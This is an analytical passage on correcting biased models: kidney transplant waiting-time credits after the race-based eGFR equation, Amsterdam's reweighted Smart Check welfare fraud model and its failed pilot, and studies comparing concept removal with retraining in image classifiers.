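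Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years each. Patients normally wait three to five years for a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

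These credits are the strongest evidence of harm from the race term, because programs had to find old test results for individual patients. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* says that the race-based equations also contributed to delays in referral to kidney specialists, but gives no figures. The credits do not show how many people died or had to start dialysis because of the delay. They also measure the delay against race-neutral equations, which tend to underestimate Black patients' kidney function, so some credits may be larger than directly measured kidney function would have justified.

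The credits seem to have led to more transplants. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so the decline does not suggest that the policy's effect wore off.

ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* adds that the rise was in kidneys from deceased donors, with no significant change in those from living donors. This supports the view that the policy caused the rise, because waiting time counts towards getting a deceased donor's kidney but not one from a relative or friend. Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that happened in early 2023 could have contributed.

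The lack of a measurable loss for other patients is somewhat surprising, since moving some people up a queue moves others down. The overall transplant rate was rising during the study, which may have hidden a small loss. The study measured only the effect of giving back waiting time, so it does not show whether the refitted equation itself has improved diagnosis or treatment.

Only 32% of Black candidates' listings gained waiting time in the policy's first year, according to an analysis by Schold that CU Anschutz describes. Some of the other candidates may never have qualified, for example because nobody diagnosed their kidney disease until their kidneys failed. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some transplant centres may also have had more resources than others to search for old laboratory results, which could be in another hospital's files.

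*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital gained no waiting time because the required laboratory results were not available. Another 109 gained between one month and 21 years. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

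## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: a model retrained on reweighted data

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Reweighting its training data closed a gap between groups in tests, but when the city tried the model on real applicants, a gap opened in the opposite direction. Reweighting the data behind the kidney equation had moved the error from one group to the other without narrowing the gap.

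Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists tested the model over eight months. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

### What the model learned from

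When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. According to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, first published in MIT Technology Review), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first selection, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess.

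Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. They were also selective labels, since outcomes existed only for people whom officials had chosen to investigate.

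Selective labels can mislead a model even if every investigation reaches the right answer. In an invented example, two groups of 5,000 applicants each have 250 serious errors. Caseworkers refer 200 people from the first group, only on strong evidence, and investigators find errors in 140 cases, or 70%. They refer 500 people from the second group on weaker suspicions, and investigators find errors in 200 cases, or 40%. Both groups have the same error rate, but a model trained on these investigations will rate the first group as riskier because caseworkers referred people from the second too readily.

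Amsterdam checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than non-Dutch citizens and men. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens and men more often. Selective labels may have caused this reversal, but the published accounts include no test of that explanation.

Wrong labels can have a different effect. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. This can happen only if the mistakes remain in the labels. An investigation that clears someone, and is recorded that way, makes that person's group look safer in the data.

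### Four ways to count wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports give the following results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

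The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch people. On the fourth measure, the model treated Dutch people worse, because its flags on them were more often wrong.

The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because the city has to check only the flagged applications. The third measure, the false positive rate, also requires knowing how many unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them.

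But the city's choice of measure made the gap look smaller. Measured by the false positive share, non-Dutch people were 29% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among people not worth investigating, they were 70% more likely. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch people in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The two measures differ because this left a smaller share of the non-Dutch group who could be wrongly flagged. Even if the false positive shares had been equal, a non-Dutch person not worth investigating would still have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch person in the same position.

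When the groups' true rates differ, a model that flags anyone wrongly cannot close all four gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this by writing that, in this case, narrowing the gap in one measure will always widen it in another. A model without errors would have no gap in the last three measures and a gap of 13 percentage points in the first, compared with 18 for the original model.

### How reweighting changes training

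During training, an error on a case with a weight of 1.25 costs as much as 1.25 ordinary errors. Among cases worth investigating, the city raised the weights of people with a Western nationality and lowered those of people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the opposite. A common formula for such weights is

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

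Suppose that half of 1,000 past investigations concerned people with a Western nationality, and that 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were worth investigating.

| Past investigations | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
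| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

After weighting, nationality no longer predicts the label. This matters even though nationality is not a feature, because other features can act as proxies for it. Suppose 300 of the non-Western people and 100 of the Western people have several registered addresses, but within each group the number of addresses is unrelated to the label. Without weights, 55% of the people with several addresses were worth investigating (180 + 40 out of 400), compared with 47% of the others, so the model would raise the score of anyone with several addresses. With the weights, both figures become 50%, and the number of addresses has no effect on the score.

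Reweighting does not change any labels. If caseworkers had wrongly treated several addresses as a sign of fraud in both groups, having several addresses would predict the label within each group, and reweighting by nationality would not remove that effect. Non-Western applicants would still get higher scores on average, because more of them have several addresses.

### From the first test to the live pilot

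The city first ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city then reweighted the training data and retrained the model. In 2023, it used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch people wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
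| Original model | Non-Dutch people 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men still wrongly flagged more often |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch people wrongly flagged more often | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

Reweighting improved the measure the city had chosen but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. In a comment reported by the Pulitzer Center, the city said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

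Before the pilot, the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. During the pilot, it flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation.

Unlike the flags in the first test, these had real consequences, but a wrong flag did not always lead to a full investigation. According to the city's entry in a public register of government algorithms (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*), an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. A second employee then investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The published accounts document wrong flags during the pilot but do not name anyone who lost benefits because of one.

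### A cut-off set for the wrong population

The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the wider population.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and that the two populations are otherwise alike. The log odds of every applicant then need to fall by

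ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.07/0.93) = 2.59

A score of 0.56 corresponds to log odds of 0.24. Subtracting 2.59 gives −2.35, or a probability of about 9%. The city would therefore have investigated people with a 9% risk as if their risk were 56%. To flag only people whose actual risk exceeded 56%, it would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. That figure is only an illustration, because caseworkers had selected the training cases for looking suspicious, so the populations differed in other ways too.

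This does not explain why the bias reversed. Suppose the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on data in which 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch people were worth investigating. If only 7% of each group were then worth investigating and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag non-Dutch people about 31% more often than Dutch people, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often.

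### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance is one possible explanation for the gap between women and men. The published accounts give the gap as a ratio, without a margin of error. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 15% of such pilots. If the model wrongly flagged 293 women and 240 men, the gap would again be 22%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in less than 1% of such pilots. The near-equality before the pilot is uncertain for the same reason and may have been partly luck.

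The applicants may also have changed between 2022 and 2023. If Dutch applicants in the pilot more often had harmless features that the model scored as risky, their share of wrong flags would rise even with the same model. The checks changed too, because enforcement staff were now judging live cases. If they were more willing to clear Dutch applicants, more flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong.

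Or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Suppose the retrained model flagged 20% of Dutch applicants and 20% of non-Dutch applicants, but only 40% of the flagged Dutch applicants were worth investigating, compared with 50% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants. The model would then have wrongly flagged 12% of all Dutch applicants and 10% of all non-Dutch applicants.

Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help to separate these explanations. If it also wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, the applicants or the checks had probably changed. If it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often, the reweighting would be the likelier cause. The comparison would be incomplete, because some applicants whom only the original model would have flagged may never have been checked. Lighthouse Reports obtained error counts for the model before and after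 reweighting, but its discussion of the pilot covers only the reweighted version.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had also warned officials in a letter that reweighting by migration background would not guarantee fairness to people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women. In a hypothetical case with four groups of equal size, a model wrongly flags 8% of Western men, 12% of Western women, 12% of non-Western men and 8% of non-Western women. The rate is 10% for both Western and non-Western people, and 10% for both men and women, yet Western women are 50% more likely than Western men to be wrongly flagged.

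The city could have reweighted by several characteristics together, but it had little data for that. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, and each group needs cases with both labels, which makes 64 combinations. The 3,400 investigations would average 53 per combination, and some combinations would have only a handful. A few unusual cases could then have a large effect on the model.

### What an edit could have changed

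The city could have cut the number of investigations without retraining the model by lowering the intercept or raising the cut-off. Either change might also have widened or narrowed the gap between groups, depending on how each group's scores were distributed.

Editing the curves might have addressed the original bias against non-Dutch applicants. There was no nationality term to delete, but an EBM adds up its contributions, so the gap between two groups' average scores splits exactly into one part per term:

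gap in average score = sum over all terms of (average contribution in group 1 − average contribution in group 2)

Suppose non-Western applicants score 0.30 higher on average, with +0.24 from the number of addresses, +0.10 from earlier benefits and −0.04 from assets. Flattening the address curve would reduce the gap to 0.06. Anyone editing the model this way would first need to check whether addresses predict errors within each nationality group. If they do, flattening the curve discards useful information; otherwise it removes only a proxy for nationality, as reweighting did in the example above.

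If the city had edited one curve, it could have listed the people whose scores changed and looked for parents among them. This is harder after reweighting, which can change all the curves at once. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal shares of wrong flags, and an edit based on the same selective records could have failed in the pilot, as the reweighted model did. The published accounts do not mention any attempt to edit the curves.

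Neither correction supplies the missing outcomes. To get them, the city would have to check a random sample of applications, including ones that look harmless. The first test showed that staff can re-examine applications without consequences for the applicants. But the sample would have to be large. The city's welfare clients' council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, so a random sample of 1,600 would contain only about 48 fraudulent ones.

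### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He accepted that the city could not definitely say it was not discriminating.

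Several advisers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the project earlier, but the welfare clients' council, officially the Participation Council, had not. Its 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates. Their objections led the city to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the experiment. They said it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate given how few applications were fraudulent. A notice about Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped.

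De Zwart thought no technical correction could make the project acceptable, because it used past behaviour to judge what people would do in future. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

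The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, as the city had believed before the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

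## Bird and object photographs: removing concepts compared with retraining

Amsterdam retrained its model on reweighted data, but nobody tested how an edited version would have performed. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compares editing with retraining for image classifiers. Enouen and Galhotra removed unwanted concepts from trained models, retrained the models on the same photographs, and retrained them on reweighted and altered photographs. Errors in their main test, which uses photographs of birds, harm nobody, but medical image classifiers could fail in the same way.

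### How concept and prototype models work

A photograph consists of thousands of pixels, and a separate curve for each pixel would tell a reader nothing. A concept bottleneck model therefore works in two stages. A neural network first scores the photograph on a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "lake". A simple formula then turns those scores into a score for each class:

class score = intercept + w1·(concept 1) + w2·(concept 2) + ...

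This second stage is a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line. A person can read its weights and remove a concept by setting that concept's weight to zero. But the first stage is still a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, so the model is only partly interpretable. For example, a score labelled "gull-like body" may partly reflect the sea behind the gull.

Early concept models needed training photographs that people had labelled with every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a network that somebody has already trained. The network summarises each photograph as a list of numbers, f. Each concept has a list of the same length, c, and its score is

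concept score = (f · c) / (length of c)²

To find the direction c for a concept, a developer can collect 50 photographs that show the concept and 50 that don't, and calculate the direction that best separates them. The developer can also get c from the concept's name by using CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The computer then fits the weights, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.

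A prototype model compares parts of the photograph with learned image patches instead of named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra used one called PIP-Net, and *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes a version with 768 prototypes. The model measures how well each prototype matches each location in the image, and the prototypes compete for each location. To score a class, the model takes each prototype's best match anywhere in the image, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can never count against a class.

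People interpret a prototype by looking at the training patches that match it best, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net's users often see prototypes with no clear meaning.

### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), waterbirds include gulls and ducks, water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

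In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the photographs right. In the test data, half of each type of bird is on each background, so the same classifier would get only 50% right.

Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on these photographs. Its average accuracy was 97.3% for the training mix of backgrounds, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of about 71% for ordinary training and about 90% for the best methods that had background labels for every training photograph. These figures come from other networks, so they are only roughly comparable with Enouen and Galhotra's results.

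### How the users' choices changed the training data

In a study published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Enouen and Galhotra trained each model three times from different random starting points. Six computer science graduate students then marked the concepts they considered irrelevant to the task. They saw ten image patches for each prototype in the prototype model and the names of the concepts used in the concept model. Two students judged each trained model.

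Removal sets the weights of the marked concepts to zero. Plain retraining starts from this edited model and continues training on the original photographs. This training changes the whole network of the prototype model, but only the weights in the concept model's final formula.

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, first uses the model to score every training photograph on the marked concepts. A photograph with a high score for "lake" probably shows a lake, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

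The next step, permutation weighting, weakens the link between those scores and the bird's label. The computer makes a copy of the data and shuffles the labels in it, so that background and bird no longer go together. It then trains a second classifier to tell shuffled pairs of scores and labels from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the photograph gets the weight

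u = η / (1 − η)

The 4,795 training photographs in the Waterbirds data include 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, and 56 of the photographs show a waterbird on land. Shuffling would produce about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land. A perfect second classifier would then estimate η as 825 / (825 + 56), or 0.936, which gives a weight of 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user.

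| Training photographs | Number | Expected number after shuffling | Ideal weight | Average weight in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

For a single yes-or-no characteristic, the ideal weights match those from the formula used to illustrate Amsterdam's reweighting. Permutation weighting can also handle many graded scores at once.

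The actual weights were less extreme than the ideal ones, so they did not completely remove the link between bird type and background. With ideal weights, 74% of both waterbirds and landbirds would be on land. With the reported average weights, the figures are about 39% for waterbirds and 88% for landbirds. One likely reason is that concept scores measure the background imperfectly. The user may also have missed some background concepts.

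The last step alters photographs to create more of the rare combinations. Photographs with low weights are the most likely to be typical cases, such as ducks on lakes, so they have the highest chance of alteration:

chance = ((largest weight − u) / (largest weight − smallest weight))²

With the ideal weights, the program would alter every waterbird on water, 93% of landbirds on land, 44% of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. For the prototype model, it pastes in five patches that match marked prototypes. For the concept model, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept, keeping 75% of the original. The label stays the same, so a duck in front of bamboo is still labelled a waterbird. The program chooses the marked concept at random, so it may add more water to a photograph of a duck on a lake.

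Finally, the computer retrains the model on the altered photographs, using the weights.

### Results for the bird photographs

The table gives accuracy on the Waterbirds test set, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Correction | Prototype model, average | Prototype model, worst group | Concept model, average | Concept model, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% ± 0.3 | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 63.5% ± 1.3 | 25.8% ± 3.0 |
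| Removal | 92.6% ± 0.4 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 61.2% ± 18.8 | 13.9% ± 15.8 |
| Plain retraining | 92.4% ± 0.1 | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 66.9% ± 2.8 | 33.2% ± 6.4 |
| Reweighting only | 93.2% ± 0.4 | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 80.0% ± 8.0 | 55.6% ± 15.2 |
| Altering photographs only | 92.4% ± 0.6 | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 64.5% ± 4.8 | 25.9% ± 11.4 |
| Full method | 93.7% ± 0.7 | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 73.6% ± 6.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 |

Removal improved the prototype model's worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points, but plain retraining afterwards reduced that gain to 0.6 points. The full method gained 7.5 points and had the best average accuracy. It still fell well short of the 90% that other networks reached when researchers supplied the true backgrounds.

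The concept model depended much more on the background from the start. Its average accuracy of 63.5% was not far above the 50% that a background-only classifier would get. Removing concepts cut its worst-group accuracy almost in half, while reweighting more than doubled it. Reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method, but with standard deviations of about 15 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

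The results for the concept model vary so much partly because users disagreed about its concepts. Pairs of users who judged the same model agreed on 97.9% of the bird prototypes but only 51.4% of the named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra also acknowledge that the concept model's results depend heavily on the random start. The six sessions used only three trained models, so they are not independent tests.

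The users' choices seem to have added something that automatic methods lacked. Enouen and Galhotra also tested two methods that use how a model learns to guess which photographs break the pattern. On the prototype model, Learning from Failure reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4%, and Just Train Twice reached 71.7%. However, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports 86% for Just Train Twice on another network, in tests where researchers knew the backgrounds of the validation photographs. Labelling the backgrounds of a small validation set may therefore be another good use of people's time.

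*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that an edit guided by only ten cleaned photographs substantially reduced an ordinary network's dependence on Waterbirds backgrounds.

### Why removal damaged the concept model

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the concept model had too few useful concepts left after the removal. It used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 prototypes in the other model. It may not have learned useful features of the birds during training because the background already predicted the label so well.

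Another possible cause is that removal shifts the balance between the classes. In an invented model, "water" scores 1 if the photograph shows water, and "webbed feet" scores 1 if the bird has them. The model calls the bird a waterbird if

4·(water) + 2·(webbed feet) − 2.5 > 0

Suppose all the waterbirds have webbed feet, none of the landbirds do, and a quarter of the training photographs show water. The water concept then adds 1 to the average score. The last column of the table shows the result of removing the concept and adding that 1 to the intercept instead.

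| Photograph | Original score | Water removed | Water removed, average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Landbird on water | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the water concept makes the model classify every bird as a landbird, although the remaining concept perfectly separates landbirds from waterbirds. Keeping the removed concept's average contribution, which happens automatically with centred EBM terms, fixes this without retraining.

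Enouen and Galhotra's results on another dataset, CelebA, suggest that such a shift happens. The task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. After removal, the concept model's average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. This is far worse than random guessing, and it could happen if the model gave nearly everyone the less common hair colour. Enouen and Galhotra do not test whether correcting the intercept would help.

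Even a well-balanced edit leaves in place any background information that other concepts carry. For example, a photograph of a bird in a bamboo forest is mostly green, so it may score highly on "green primary color" whatever color the bird is.

A linear formula can make this leakage worse. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives a simulated example in which the outcome depends on only one concept, but the relationship is not a straight line. A second concept is an imperfect copy of part of the first. A linear model explains 80% of the variation with the first concept alone and 94% with both, because the second helps it approximate the bend. A model that can fit curves explains 99% and hardly uses the second concept. Someone reading the linear model could therefore wrongly conclude that the outcome depends on the second concept.

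### Why plain retraining found new backgrounds

Enouen and Galhotra list the concepts with the largest weights before and after retraining. The original concept model used "lake" and "harbor" to recognise waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After users removed the background concepts, plain retraining gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo".

Correlated features took on the removed effect, as they do when developers refit a model without race. If the original model did not use "water" and "bamboo", users could not have prevented this by marking those concepts earlier, because they saw only the concepts the model used.

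A second round of marking might catch the replacements, but Enouen and Galhotra do not report one. It would probably miss some, since a concept such as "green primary color" sounds like a description of the bird. Users also depend on the concept list to show them what the model uses. The researchers included many background concepts so that a model could use them openly. If "lake" were not on the list, the same signal might be hidden in "duck-like body", and nobody would think to remove it.

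After the full method, the concept model's main concepts all described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hawk-like body", although the waterbird concepts "orange eyes" and "orange nape" look less convincing. The names suggest that the model relied less on backgrounds, but the improvement in worst-group accuracy is better evidence of this.

### Cats, dogs and hair colour

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the comparison with photographs of cats and dogs from MetaShift, a collection that groups images by what else they show. The unwanted pattern was whether the animal was indoors or outdoors in MetaShift, and the person's sex in CelebA. The six users chose the concepts to remove for MetaShift, and a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose them for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

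| Correction | MetaShift, prototype model | MetaShift, concept model | CelebA, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% ± 2.0 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Removal | 55.0% ± 2.6 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 6.5% ± 9.1 |
| Plain retraining | 53.3% ± 2.1 | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 22.2% ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 56.1% ± 1.3 | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 53.3% ± 5.3 |
| Full method | 57.3% ± 3.1 | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 51.3% ± 3.9 |

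The methods rank in much the same order as for the birds. Removal again helped the prototype model slightly and harmed the concept model. After plain retraining, the model again relied on a replacement concept. When users removed "bookcase", it used "bedroom" to recognise cats.

The full method's large improvement on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Plain retraining raised average accuracy to 79.9%, but the resulting model was wrong for almost four in five people in its worst group.

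The language model also chose concepts to remove for the bird photographs, and it removed more than the human users did. With these choices, removal alone reduced worst-group accuracy to 2.5%, while the full method resulted in 58.3%. Removing too many concepts may do little damage if the model is then retrained on better data.

The results were weaker for photographs of skin lesions, where the unwanted patterns included rulers, hair and ink marks. The full method raised the AUC from 0.393 to 0.580, which is still too close to guessing for a doctor to rely on.

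### Earlier tests in which removal helped

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found removal much more successful. They used MetaShift to create ten tasks, each with five kinds of object. In every task, one kind always appeared with the same other thing in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. For example, every training photograph of a table might include a dog, while the test photographs of tables include a cat.

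The researchers removed the companion's weight from the affected class, so that "dog" no longer counted towards "table". Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%. When they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep their total the same, the average reached 75.0%. Removal alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten tasks, but none lost accuracy when the weights were also rescaled. This supports the idea that part of the damage in Enouen and Galhotra's concept models came from a shift in the balance between classes.

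In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited nine models. They saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class but did not know which companion had caused the problem. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per model.

| Correction | Accuracy for the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Removing random concepts | 60.4% |
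| Removing the concepts users chose | 71.9% |
| Removing the best concepts according to test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on photographs like those in the test | 82.4% |

All 30 users improved accuracy on average across their nine models. The random removals show that this improvement did not come just from having fewer concepts. But retraining on photographs without the misleading companion improved accuracy twice as much as the users' edits did. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test plain retraining, so their results don't contradict Enouen and Galhotra's finding that better training data work best.

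Removal was also easier in the five-class tasks because only one class had a misleading companion, and the other four could still provide a sensible comparison. In Waterbirds, the background had influenced both classes, so removing it took away much of what the model used to tell them apart. The two studies also use different measures, with the five-class study reporting accuracy for the affected class and the Waterbirds study reporting accuracy for whichever group does worst.

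Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a hybrid model that adds a direct link from the neural network to the prediction, to recover accuracy lost by predicting from concepts alone. In the ten tasks, removal with rescaling improved this model by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the ordinary concept model. The direct link could still carry information about the companion, which editing the concepts could not remove.

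### Choosing new weights without retraining the network

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster way to edit prototype models. Many different sets of final-layer weights often fit the training photographs almost equally well, and the paper's software approximates all these sets with one formula. When a user rejects a prototype, the software looks for a set in which that prototype's weight is zero. The prototypes and the rest of the neural network stay the same.

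If w* is the best-fitting list of weights, the software accepts another list w if

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ (highest error allowed) − (lowest error)

H is a table of numbers that describes how quickly the training error rises as the weights move away from w*. Suppose there are two prototypes, each with a weight of 1, that usually match the same photographs. If their weights change by d1 and d2, the error might rise by

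½(d1² + d2²) + 0.9·d1·d2

Removing the first prototype sets d1 to −1. The error then rises by 0.5 if the second weight stays at 1, but by only 0.095 if that weight increases to 1.9. If the allowed increase in error is 0.1, the software would accept only the second solution. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

This is sensible if the first prototype is redundant. If both prototypes represent the same unwanted background, the second takes over from the first. The method is closer to retraining the final formula than to deleting a weight, because the new weights must still fit the original training data. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* has the related aim of updating a model after someone removes concepts or training data, without retraining it from scratch.

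To test their software, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each, and left another 100 species without squares. They recruited members of the public online to remove prototypes that showed only the squares. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20 who had found too few of these prototypes or removed too many unrelated ones. The other 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes. The table shows how different corrections based on their choices affected accuracy on validation photographs.

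| Correction | Computing time | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Setting weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Removing prototypes and retraining the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Choosing another well-fitting set of weights | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Retraining the network with a penalty for marked patches | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues' method was fast and avoided most of the loss from simple deletion, but it did not improve accuracy. The validation photographs contained no squares, so prototypes that matched only squares had little to respond to, and removing them could not correct many errors. In Waterbirds, every test photograph has a background, and half of the backgrounds suggest the wrong answer. Stopping the model from using the background can therefore correct errors, provided it can still recognise the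 birds.

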